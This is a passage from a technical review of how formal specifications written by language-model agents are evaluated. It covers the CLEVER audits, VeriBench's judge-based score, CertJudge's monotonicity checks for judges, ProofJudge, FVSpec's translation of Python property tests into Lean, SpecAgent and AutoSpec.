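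Whether this is a fault depends on the task. Problem 29 is to return the strings that begin with a given prefix, and its reference, like the one for problem 30, accepts the results in any order. LeetProof's uniqueness check assumes that each input has only one correct output, so it flags any reference that ignores order. GPT-5.4 apparently made a similar assumption, so the agreement between the two methods doesn't confirm that the assumption is right.

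Problem 96 is worth rechecking. It asks for a list of the primes below a given number, and a reference that doesn't specify the order would explain both flags. The audit reports no second reading of this problem because Claude's specification was provably equivalent to the reference. That equivalence can't settle the dispute, because if the reference is too weak, Claude's specification is too.

The benchmark's developers have not settled these cases either. They acknowledged all 18 problems that Feng and colleagues reported, including 29 and 30, but they also accepted the audit's findings about the benchmark, which treat those two references as valid. On a borderline case, their agreement may mean only that they saw the point. Their agreement is much less likely to be mere politeness when no program can satisfy the reference, or when a constant answer satisfies it.

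### Combining the checks

When equivalence cannot be proved, Sosso and colleagues propose having an agentic judge assess the specification and also testing it with property-based tests. They also propose having the model write a program and prove that it meets the model's own specification, which can expose a contradictory, vacuous or loose specification that passed the equivalence check. They recommend combining these signals rather than relying on any one of them.

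The audit's figures support the proposal, with some reservations about what each part can contribute. Proving a program against a specification works best for exposing specifications that no program can satisfy. It did badly on reference specifications that were too weak, and there is no reason to expect better when the model writes the weak specification itself. Random tests are good at finding wrong outputs that a weak specification accepts, and they take minutes, so it makes sense to run them first. Only the judge compares the specification with the English description, and the tests depend on that description only through their expected outputs.

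Without a reference, the judge would also lose the second specification that made its proof attempts informative. Another model could write a replacement from the same English, and the judge could try to prove the two equivalent. The audit's method doesn't require either specification to be a trusted reference, since the agents had to decide which was wrong anyway. However, specifications by different authors can share a mistake, as the repeated mistakes in problems 20, 95 and 97 show, and the equivalence proof then succeeds.

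A harness that combines the checks also needs a rule for when they disagree, and a majority vote would be a poor one. On problem 30, GPT-5.4 and the random tests both flag the reference as faulty, while Claude classifies it as one of two valid readings of the description. A vote would reject a reference that many programmers would accept. It is better to ask the user about the disputed case, here whether [2,3,5] is an acceptable answer for [5,3,−5,2], and record the decision in the description before scoring anyone against it.

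## Testing the judge itself: CertJudge

To measure a judge's errors, researchers need correct answers to compare with its verdicts. Agarwal and colleagues used hidden Codeforces tests and found that their judge had a 26% false acceptance rate. Most projects have nothing comparable, so they ask people to rate a sample of specifications and measure how closely the judge agrees with them.

The result holds only for the judge tested, because a new model, a reworded prompt or a different pass mark can change the verdicts. In *Certifying the Judge*, Hersch, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that each such change currently requires new human ratings. This is slightly overstated, since existing ratings of the same specifications stay valid when the judge changes. But a team that chooses the prompt whose verdicts best match those ratings needs new ones to test its choice.

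### VeriBench: a score that depends on a judge

*Certifying the Judge* shares all nine of its authors with *VeriBench* (Miranda, Daruru and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that has this problem. *VeriBench* gives a coding agent a Python program with its tests. The agent has to write a Lean version of the program, state theorems about it and prove them. The full benchmark has 884 tasks, but the main results come from 176 reference files that the agents don't see, each with its own program and theorems.

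A proof of equivalence is hard to obtain here because each agent chooses its own data types. A reference theorem about lists of natural numbers may not even typecheck for a program that works on arrays of integers. Miranda and colleagues tried applying the reference theorems directly to the agents' programs in early drafts, and dropped the idea because the type errors said nothing about correctness. They use a judge instead, and combine its score with two mechanical ones:

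skill = (C × P × E)^(1/3)

C is 1 if the file compiles and 0 otherwise. P is the share of the agent's theorems that have a complete proof. E is the judge's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how close the agent's theorems are to being equivalent to those in the reference. An agent can raise P by stating only easy theorems, which E is meant to penalise.

Stanford Trustworthy AI Research's explainer, *VeriBench*, gives the example of a function that copies bytes into a buffer only if they fit. The reference includes the theorem that if the copy succeeds, the source is no longer than the destination. A file that omits this theorem can still compile and prove everything it states, so only E can reflect the omission.

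| System | Compiles (C) | Own theorems proved (P) | Judged equivalence (E) | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 1.000 | 0.237 | 0.102 | 0.289 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.114 | 0.098 | 0.224 |
| One call to Sonnet 4.6 | 0.310 | 0.282 | 0.105 | 0.209 |
| Leanstral v2 | 0.292 | 0.065 | 0.058 | 0.103 |

The formula multiplies the factors so that a strong one can't hide a weak one. An ordinary average would give Codex 0.45. Miranda and colleagues conclude that stating the right theorems is at least as hard for these agents as proving them. The models are from early 2026, and newer ones may do better. The conclusion also depends on whether E measures what it should.

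To compute E, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads both sets of theorem statements and rates their equivalence from 0 to 10 three times, and E is based on the median. The comparison with human ratings used a different judge, GPT-5.3-Codex, with a different prompt and a scale from 0 to 5. On 75 files, its scores had a correlation of 0.61 with the human ratings, but a rank correlation of only 0.38. The Sonnet judge, which produced the scores in the table, was not compared with human ratings. It also graded files that Claude Code had written using the same model.

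In an earlier version of the preprint, Miranda and colleagues reported a more reassuring correlation of 0.70 after adjusting the judge's scores to fit human ratings on other tasks. The workshop abstract of *VeriBench* gives the same figure. They withdrew that figure as a headline result in the later version because part of the software needed to rerun the analysis was missing. When they applied the same kind of adjustment to GPT-5.3-Codex's scores, the correlation fell to 0.21.

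The human ratings are noisy. Five people supplied 490 of them, and the correlation between two raters averaged 0.50. GPT-5.3-Codex reached 0.96 when compared with only the stricter group of raters. A judge's measured agreement with humans therefore depends a good deal on who the raters are, and collecting new ratings for a new judge would reintroduce this noise.

### Four checks that need no human ratings

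*CertJudge* and *Certifying the Judge*, both presented at ICML 2026, describe the same way to test a judge without asking people about each new one. A tester makes controlled changes to a Lean file and checks that the judge's score moves in the right direction. The protocol covers judges that compare a candidate with a reference.

Let J(c, g) be the score, from 0 to 1, that the judge gives candidate c against reference g. A natural way to write the four conditions is:

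- **Identity:** J(g, g) = 1. An exact copy of the reference gets full marks.
- **Bug monotonicity:** J(c′, g) < J(c, g) if c′ is c with a bug inserted.
- **Specification monotonicity:** J(c₂, g) ≤ J(c₁, g) if c₂ is c₁ with one of the reference's requirements removed.
- **Stability:** the scores for the same c and g differ little when the tester repeats the call or rewords the prompt.

Each condition can fail on a concrete example, as in property-based testing. Here the program under test is the judge, and a counterexample is a pair of files that it scores in the wrong order.

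The specification for the largest entry of a non-empty list shows how this works. The reference postcondition is

```
r ∈ xs ∧ ∀ x ∈ xs, x ≤ r
```

A deliberately crude edit-distance judge makes a good test subject. It counts the symbols that must change to turn the reference into the candidate, divides by the length of the reference (12 symbols, counting the comma), and subtracts the result from 1, with a minimum score of 0. The score does not depend on what the formula means.

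| Candidate | Condition | Required score | Edit-distance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Identity | 1 | 1.00 |
| "≤" changed to "≥" | Bug | Below 1 | 0.92 |
| "r ∈ xs" removed | Specification | No more than 1 | 0.67 |
| Both requirements removed, leaving "True" | Specification | No more than the row above | 0.00 |
| "r ∈ xs" removed, scored again | Stability | Close to 0.67 | 0.67 |

The crude judge meets every requirement, yet it gives 0.92 to the candidate with "≥", which requires the smallest entry instead of the largest and so accepts only 1 for [3,1,2]. The least-upper-bound version of the postcondition is equivalent to the reference on non-empty lists but at least twice as long. Its edit distance is therefore at least 12, and it scores 0, the same as "True".

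Hersch and colleagues included an edit-distance judge among their controls. Their full protocol may or may not mark it down, depending on details beyond the four inequalities, such as how far a score has to fall after a serious bug. A fifth check would expose it directly by rewriting the candidate in an equivalent form and requiring the score to stay the same. Lean can prove that the two versions are equivalent, so this check needs no human ratings either.

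### The trust index

CertJudge combines the four results into one number for each judge, the trust index TIvar, which also accounts for the variance of the scores. The two abstracts give no formula for TIvar. Hersch and colleagues call it one calibrated version of the protocol and don't claim that its weighting suits every judge. They still need a small set of human ratings for the calibration.

*VeriBench* defines a simpler trust index that illustrates the difficulty of combining agreement with stability:

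TI = √(ρ / σ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's average scores and the human ratings, and σ is the typical standard deviation of repeated scores, as a fraction of the scale. With ρ = 0.6 and σ = 0.05, the index is about 3.5. Halving σ raises the index to 4.9.

As σ approaches 0, this index grows without limit. A judge that always repeats its scores, as the edit-distance judge does, would therefore beat every judge whose scores vary at all, even if its correlation with human ratings were barely above zero. The index also needs human ratings to compute ρ for each new judge, whereas TIvar uses the four automatic checks.

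### How well it ranked eight judges

Hersch and colleagues tested TIvar on eight judge configurations, which included frontier models with various prompts, weaker baselines, an edit-distance judge and random scoring. They ranked the eight by TIvar and by agreement with human ratings, and compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation:

1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Here n is the number of judges and d is the difference between a judge's two ranks. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical and averages 0 if they are unrelated. It was 0.905 with the first set of human labels, 0.738 with the second and 0.833 with the average of the two.

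These correlations are high, but with eight judges a rough 95% interval around 0.833 runs from 0.3 to 0.97. The weak judges and controls also make the ranking easier. If four of the eight judges were obviously bad, an index that could separate them from the good four but ordered each group at random would have an average correlation of 0.76, and would reach 0.833 or more about 28% of the time. A team choosing between two good prompts for the same frontier model needs the index to order good judges correctly, and a test on frontier judges alone would measure that better.

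Specification monotonicity was the best single predictor of agreement with people, followed by bug monotonicity. Identity and stability were weaker predictors, which makes sense because almost any judge can recognise an exact copy, and a stable judge can still repeat the same mistake. A team with little time should probably start by removing requirements one at a time and watching how the score changes.

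*CertJudge* also reports using the calibrated judge to rank methods of generating theorems on VeriBench. It presents the correlations as evidence about the validation set and does not claim that the judge will be reliable elsewhere.

### Faults that the checks leave out

A judge can pass all four checks and still miss faults unlike the inserted ones. The faulty reference specification for string length in CLEVER contains all the right clauses, but missing parentheses change their meaning. A judge that checks each clause separately would notice a removed clause or a changed symbol, but would probably give this specification a high score. A tester has to insert faults of this kind to find out whether a judge catches them.

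Missing requirements were Claude's most common fault in the audit of CLEVER, which may partly explain why specification monotonicity predicts so well. But removing requirements tests only whether a judge catches specifications that are too weak. A judge that checks only whether the reference's requirements are present would miss an extra condition, and specification monotonicity would not reveal this unless the tester also added requirements.

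Another difficulty is that the protocol treats the reference as correct. In CLEVER's problem 24, the reference for the largest proper divisor accepts 0. An agentic judge given an exact copy of this reference might find the fault, prove it in Lean and lower the score, and so fail the identity check. The lower score is an error if the judge's task is to measure similarity to the reference, but it is more useful than a full score to someone who wants to know whether the specification is right.

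VeriBench's references have weaknesses too. On average, only about 57% of the theorems in a reference file had a complete proof, so some of the others may be false. The paper includes a simplified reference for the maximum of two numbers. Its theorems state that swapping the numbers does not change the result and that the maximum of a number and itself is that number. Both are also true of the minimum, so a perfect equivalence score against them would not show that a specification describes the maximum.

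A team could certify a judge on tasks that have a reference and then use it on tasks that don't. But the judge would then be comparing a formula with English instead of with another formula, and the published correlations don't cover that comparison. It would help to repeat the test with the same changes, showing the judge only the English description instead of the reference. Removing "r ∈ xs" should still lower the score.

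### ProofJudge: a judge with access to the library

Agentic judges are harder to test for stability because they can look up different things on each run. In *ProofJudge*, Caldwell (2026) measured the stability of judges that review contributions to Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. All the contributions have valid proofs, so the judges assess quality: whether each contribution reuses existing results, uses automation well, has a clear structure, states a useful theorem and follows the library's conventions.

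Each of the 218 pairs in the test set contains a contributor's first submission and the version Mathlib accepted after review. The judge sees one version at a time and gives it five scores from 1 to 10, which the software combines into a total. The judge can make up to 20 tool calls to search the library as it stood when the contribution arrived. It agrees with the reviewers if the accepted version gets the higher total.

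| Judge | Agreement with reviewers | Cost per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.8% | $1.39 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 75.2% | $0.19 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 70.2% | $0.14 |
| Inkling Small | 69.3% | $0.13 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 68.7% | $0.14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 63.5% | $0.03 |

In one pair, the first version rebuilt a result that Mathlib already had. In every run, every judge searched the library, found the existing result, quoted it and lowered the score. A judge that read only the submission could raise this objection only if it recalled the existing result.

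Caldwell reports no results for the same judges without the library, so it is unclear how much access to it helped overall. There are also two reasons to discount the top score a little. Claude Sonnet 5 helped select the pairs by identifying contributions that had changed significantly between versions, and it may favour the kinds of changes it identified. The accepted versions are in a public library, so they may have been in the models' training data.

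When a judge was run again on the same pairs, between a fifth and nearly half of its verdicts changed. One experiment gave p = 0.34 in one run and p = 0.006 in another, so a researcher who ran it once could have reported either no effect or a clear one. Such judges can still be right more often than not, which fits Hersch and colleagues' finding that stability alone predicts little. But one verdict is weak evidence about a file, so a harness should run the judge several times before rejecting anything.

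### What needs a judge at all

VeriBench's first author has argued for giving judges less to do. Miranda (2026), in *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof*, criticises QEDBench, a benchmark that used more than 1,000 hours of expert grading to measure how reliably models grade university-level proofs written in English. The argument has four steps:

1. People want LLM judges because nobody can check a long argument line by line, but Lean can do that once the argument is formal.
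2. The hard part of making it formal is translating the statement, and a capable agent can then find the proof.
3. Lean's verdict on that proof doesn't depend on any model's opinion, whereas several judges can agree and all be wrong.
4. The only question left for a judge is whether the formal statement means what the author meant.

I find this argument largely convincing for checking correctness. The audit of CLEVER supports the second step, since the agents seldom failed to find an equivalence proof when one existed, while half the statements people had written were faulty. But the argument leaves the judge with the task that is hardest to check, and the human ratings in VeriBench show how uncertain the judge's verdicts can be.

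The argument also assumes that someone can formalise the proof. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* tested a small, 7-billion-parameter translation model on competition problems. The model produced a proof for only 28% of them, and a manual audit found about 43% of those proofs faithful to the problem, or roughly 12% of all problems. Larger models should do much better. But until translation is reliable, many proofs will exist only in English, so a benchmark like QEDBench still measures something people need.

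Judges can also help during proof search. In *Magenta* (2026), a system that alternates between informal reasoning and Lean, one judge checks the formal statement against the original problem. When Lean rejects a proof, a second judge decides whether the mathematics is wrong or only the Lean code, and the system then rethinks the argument or repairs the code. A mistake by the second judge wastes time but can't make Lean accept an invalid proof, so the guarantee still depends on Lean and the first judge. ProofJudge uses judges differently, to assess qualities that Lean doesn't check.

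Lean can't confirm that a statement is faithful, but it can sometimes prove that the statement is false or that its assumptions contradict each other, so Miranda's claim that a wrong statement "has no formal oracle" is too strong. *ProofPatch* (2026) combines this kind of evidence from Lean with an LLM judge of mathematical statements. The judge assessed 84.5% of the statements correctly, and showing it the evidence didn't help, because it had already flagged most of the same faults.

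The judge did much worse on graduate-level statements. It flagged 78 of 143 as unfaithful, and 40 of those flags were correct. The formal evidence flagged only eight, seven of them correctly. A proof that a statement is false doesn't always mean the statement is unfaithful, since a faithful translation of a false claim is also false. When *ProofPatch* used the formal evidence to override the judge across the whole collection, seven verdicts changed, five for the better.

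## Specifications for real-world code: FVSpec

The benchmarks so far mostly grade specifications of single functions, often taken from programming puzzles that come with a fairly exact description. Ordinary software seldom has such a description and almost never has a reference specification, but some of it has property-based tests that its developers wrote to check their code. FVSpec, a benchmark that the research company Galois released in June 2026, turns these tests into Lean specifications.

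*FVSpec* (Dougherty, von Hippel and colleagues, 2026) searched public Python projects for tests that use the Hypothesis library. Most of the 54,345 tests it found were duplicates, often from copies of the same project. Counts of the remaining tests differ between versions of the paper, and the project's website, Galois' *FVSpec*, still shows the earlier counts. Where the versions differ, the figures below come from the latest one.

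| | Earlier version | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 11,039 | 7,413 |
| Projects | 333 | 497 |
| Tests with at least one translation | 2,772 (25%) | 2,623 (35%) |
| Lean specifications | 9,415 | 9,415 |

An earlier version also gives a success rate of 85%, but that figure divides specifications by tests, and one test can have up to 15 specifications. Nearly two thirds of the tests have no translation that compiles. The rest are probably easier than average, so FVSpec may make ordinary software look easier to specify than it is.

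### From a Python test to a Lean theorem

The abstract mentions three agents, but in the pipeline that Dougherty and colleagues describe, one agent does all the translating:

1. A parser extracts the function under test and the project's own functions that it depends on. If Python only decides at run time which function to call, the parser may fail, and the agent gets a stub with generic types.
2. The agent writes two Lean files. One is a copy of the program. The other has a theorem for each assertion in the test, with Lean's placeholder "sorry" where the proof should go.
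3. Lean checks the files and returns any errors to the agent, which has up to 16 rounds to fix them.
4. Ordinary software discards duplicates and files that don't compile, and Claude Haiku 4.5 labels each remaining specification easy or hard to prove.

The agent has to work out the property from a test that is a sequence of commands. It also has to deal with side effects, such as writing to a database or reading the clock, which Lean functions don't have. It translates the parts that matter to the property and declares the rest as axioms, which here are names with types but no definitions.

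Dougherty and colleagues' main example comes from a program that manages "runners", the machines that carry out GitHub jobs. If a job has waited too long to start, the program should add a runner, unless the group is already at its maximum. In simplified form, the test is:

```
group := a group with one idle runner and a maximum of 2
assert: group has 1 runner
job.created_at := now
job.started_at := now + timeout - 15 minutes
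enqueue the job's webhook
assert: group has 1 runner
job.started_at := now + timeout + 15 minutes
enqueue the webhook
assert: group has 2 runners
enqueue the webhook
assert: group has 2 runners
```

A webhook is the message that reports the job to the program. The agent introduced 17 axioms, among them the database, the queue and the operation that handles a webhook. Its theorem for the third assertion comes to this:

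```
given: group has 1 runner in state s
given: 1 < group.max
given: started_at - created_at > timeout
given: s' = after_enqueue(s, group, webhook, settings)
prove: group has 2 runners in state s'
```

The theorem is more general than the test because it covers any wait above the timeout and any maximum above 1. This generality fits the comment in the test, which describes the rule in general terms.

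However, the printed theorem has a fault that Dougherty and colleagues don't mention. It doesn't connect the two times to the webhook, although in the test they belong to the webhook's job. If a job started immediately, the real program would be right not to add a runner, but the theorem still requires one because it applies to any two times that are further apart than the timeout. The specification is therefore too strong, and it needs two more hypotheses to tie the times to the webhook.

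Even with that repair, the theorem would be hard to use. Dougherty and colleagues intend such theorems to hold for every interpretation of the axioms, but this one is false if handling a webhook changes nothing, because the group then still has one runner. Lean can prove it only if another axiom describes what handling a webhook does, and the proof would then rest on that axiom instead of the Python code. An axiom can reasonably replace a database whose details don't affect the property, but here it also replaces the scheduling rule that the developer wanted to test.

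Random testing can't expose either problem, because Lean can't evaluate an operation that has no definition. An agent that tried to prove the theorem would be more likely to expose them, because it would get stuck without any fact about when the job started, much as the agents in the CLEVER audit got stuck on misplaced guards.

### A score for structure

Dougherty and colleagues have no reference specification to compare against, so they grade translations by "structural faithfulness", a weighted average of five scores for how well the Lean version covers the test's parameters, types, input generators, assertions and dependencies. The median is 0.65. They call the score a heuristic and warn that a high value doesn't guarantee that the translation means the same as the test.

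FVSpec gives an example from a Python library for public warning messages. The library stores each alert in a dictionary, under a key made from the alert's sender, identifier and time. A new alert with an existing key replaces the old one, and some messages delete alerts. The agent never saw this code and invented a list that only grows. In its translation, which scored 0.75, the theorem is that adding alerts one by one to an empty list gives back the same list. This is true of the invented list, but in the real library two alerts with the same key leave one entry, so the property also needs the condition that no two keys are equal. The test's input generator ensured this, but the agent didn't see the generator because it was outside the test.

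Part of that score came from a flaw in the measure. If the parser finds no dependencies, a translation automatically gets full marks for covering them, which happened for 40.3% of the specifications. The agent therefore gets credit where it may have had to guess what the program does. This flaw also weakens Dougherty and colleagues' inference that the quality of a specification hardly depends on having the program. They base it on two groups with almost the same mean score: the 59% of specifications for which the agent wrote a full copy of the program (0.67) and the 41% for which it left a stub (0.68). But the automatic marks could be hiding a difference if many of the stubs are cases where the parser found nothing.

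The benchmark keeps every translation that compiles, about 3.6 per translated test, and flags the best. One translation may cover the assertions better while another keeps more of the parameters. For 32% of the tests with several translations (65% in an earlier version), no translation was at least as good as the others on every score. Keeping them all also lets users look for disagreements, since two translations of the same assertion that differ in meaning can't both be faithful. Comparing translations is awkward, though, because each may define its own data types. VeriBench uses a judge for the same reason.

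Dougherty and colleagues then asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 to supply the missing proofs. On average, the models completed 70% of 100 sampled easy problems and 49% of 100 hard ones, or about 57% when weighted by the benchmark's mix of easy and hard problems. Newer models would surely do better. But proving the alert theorem, which the grader labelled easy, would count as a success. A proof about a stub can't use anything about how the function works, so what it establishes isn't specific to the developer's code.

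### What a developer's test supplies, and what it leaves out

Unlike LeetProof's test cases, a developer's test is evidence of intent that did not come from a model. In FVSpec, someone who knew the project wrote the property before any model translated it, and probably ran it against the real program many times. FVAPPS had no such evidence because a model inferred its properties. In that earlier collection, a program that always returns 0 could satisfy the specification for an election problem.

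But developers write tests to catch mistakes, and a test can do that without describing everything a function should do. A common property is the round trip:

for every x: decode(encode(x)) = x.

This catches many bugs in a program that saves and loads data. But it also holds if both functions return their input unchanged, so it does not specify any particular format. *Formally verifying Erlang/Elixir programs with embedded Lean proofs* (Valim, 2026) lists three properties of sorting: the result is in order, it has the same entries as the input, and sorting it again changes nothing. A function that always returns the empty list satisfies the first and the last. If a project tests only those two, a perfect translation of the tests is still too weak to specify sorting.

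Faithfulness to the test and strength therefore need separate checks. LeetProof's uniqueness check would flag a faithful round-trip theorem because many encodings satisfy it. To fix this, a model would have to add requirements the developer never stated. Combining all of a project's tests would help, but half of the projects in FVSpec have four or fewer tests.

Some tests can't be translated into meaningful theorems. Dougherty and colleagues give the example of an assertion that a response takes less than 100 milliseconds, which loses its meaning once an axiom replaces the clock.

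### Judging strength from the program: SpecAgent

A team with no suitable tests can start from the code. *SpecAgent* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses agents to write specifications for C programs and check them with the verifier Frama-C. Weak specifications pass this check easily, so another agent, the critic, looks for missing postconditions and overly restrictive preconditions. SpecAgent can also run a probe that, like DafnyCert's first step, tries to prove that two calls with the same input return the same value. If the proof fails, the critic receives the failed proof and any counterexample, then decides whether to strengthen the specification or send the whole plan back. The probe checks only the return value, but C functions often deliver results by writing to memory, so it can miss a specification that doesn't fully determine those results.

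Ma and colleagues tested SpecAgent on 50 programs from 14 projects. The programs averaged 456 lines and already had trusted specifications. Precision is the share of generated conditions that are correct for the program. Recall is the share of trusted conditions that match a generated one, meaning Frama-C can prove that each implies the other.

| Set-up | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| SpecAgent without the critic, DeepSeek-V4 | 94.79% | 82.08% |
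| SpecAgent, DeepSeek-V4 | 96.82% | 88.95% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 | 96.14% | 82.39% |

Adding the critic raised recall by about 7 points, and by a similar amount with GPT-5. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain may come from the extra rounds of work. Recall also depends on whether Frama-C can use the program's body when comparing conditions. If it could, any two conditions that are true of the program's output would count as equivalent, even if one were much stronger than the other.

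In a second experiment, Ma and colleagues counted how many of 811 whole-program properties Frama-C could prove with the help of the generated specifications. It proved 604 (74%) with SpecAgent's specifications and 523 with those from Codex. This test is practical for real code because it doesn't need a reference specification for each function. But it is undemanding in one respect, because 542 of the properties concern the absence of run-time errors, and a specification can help prove that while leaving out most of what the program is meant to do.

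Both experiments treat the program as correct, so a specification that describes a bug also counts as correct. Developers' tests complement SpecAgent's specifications, which are more complete but repeat the code's mistakes. A test is only partial, but it can expose a bug because it is independent of the code.

### Translating the program mechanically: AutoSpec

The alert library shows what can go wrong when a model rewrites the program as well as the property. Crichton (2026), in *Proof-Oriented Programming in Verus vs. Lean*, describes the general problem, that many tools verify a model of a system instead of the system. Li and Wang (2026), in *AUTOSPEC*, avoid a model-written copy by translating Rust programs into Lean with Aeneas, a tool that works from the Rust compiler's own intermediate form. (Ma and colleagues compare SpecAgent with an older, unrelated tool that is also called AutoSpec.)

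The benchmark has 159 programs with handwritten specifications. Li and Wang checked each one by running the program's Rust tests, translating those tests to confirm that the Lean version gives the same outputs, and having a reviewer agent look for edge cases that would make the theorem unprovable or trivially true. Claude Opus 5.5 proved 73.0% of the specifications, while the older Opus 4.5 proved only 3.8%. These rates measure how well the agents write proofs, not the quality of the specifications.

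Mechanical translation removes one source of error, because no model can swap a dictionary for a list. But Aeneas handles only part of Rust, so Li and Wang first had to rewrite some programs into a simpler form, which could introduce mistakes. They also replace the computer's integers with unbounded ones, so adding two signed 32-bit integers of 2 billion each overflows in Rust but gives 4 billion in the Lean version. Fractions become exact, so a proof does not cover rounding errors.

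Agents can also copy a program by hand if someone tests the copies thoroughly. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had agents rewrite functions from the main Python interpreter in Lean, line by line. They compared each copy with real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, and a second agent reviewed the work. By November, 4,071 functions had passed. FVSpec's translation of the alert library would probably have failed such a comparison on the first input that contained two alerts with the same key. In Valim's project, Lynx, developers write properties in Erlang or Elixir, the languages of their programs, and software translates them into Lean, so no model has to infer the properties from a test.

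None of this makes the property itself right. Li and Wang print their specification for LU decomposition, a standard way of factoring a matrix. The program reorders the rows of a matrix A and returns the order together with two triangular matrices L and U. The theorem requires

P · A = L · U,

where P is the matrix that reorders the rows. But it never requires the returned order to contain each row exactly once. Take the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 1). A faulty program could return an "order" that uses the first row twice, with these factors:

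```
P · A = | 3  1 |      L = | 1  0 |      U = | 3  1 |
        | 3  1 |          | 1  1 |          | 0  0 |
```

The product L · U has the rows (3, 1) and (3, 1), so the equation holds even though the program ignored the second row of A. The equation can be satisfied in the same way for a matrix of any size. The specification is too weak, and Li and Wang's three checks were poorly suited to finding this. The tests concern the program and its translation, both of which may be correct. The reviewer agent was looking for theorems that are impossible or trivial to prove, and this one is neither. Changing one entry of a correct order and recomputing the factors could expose the fault. A reviewer could also find it by asking what else the equation allows.
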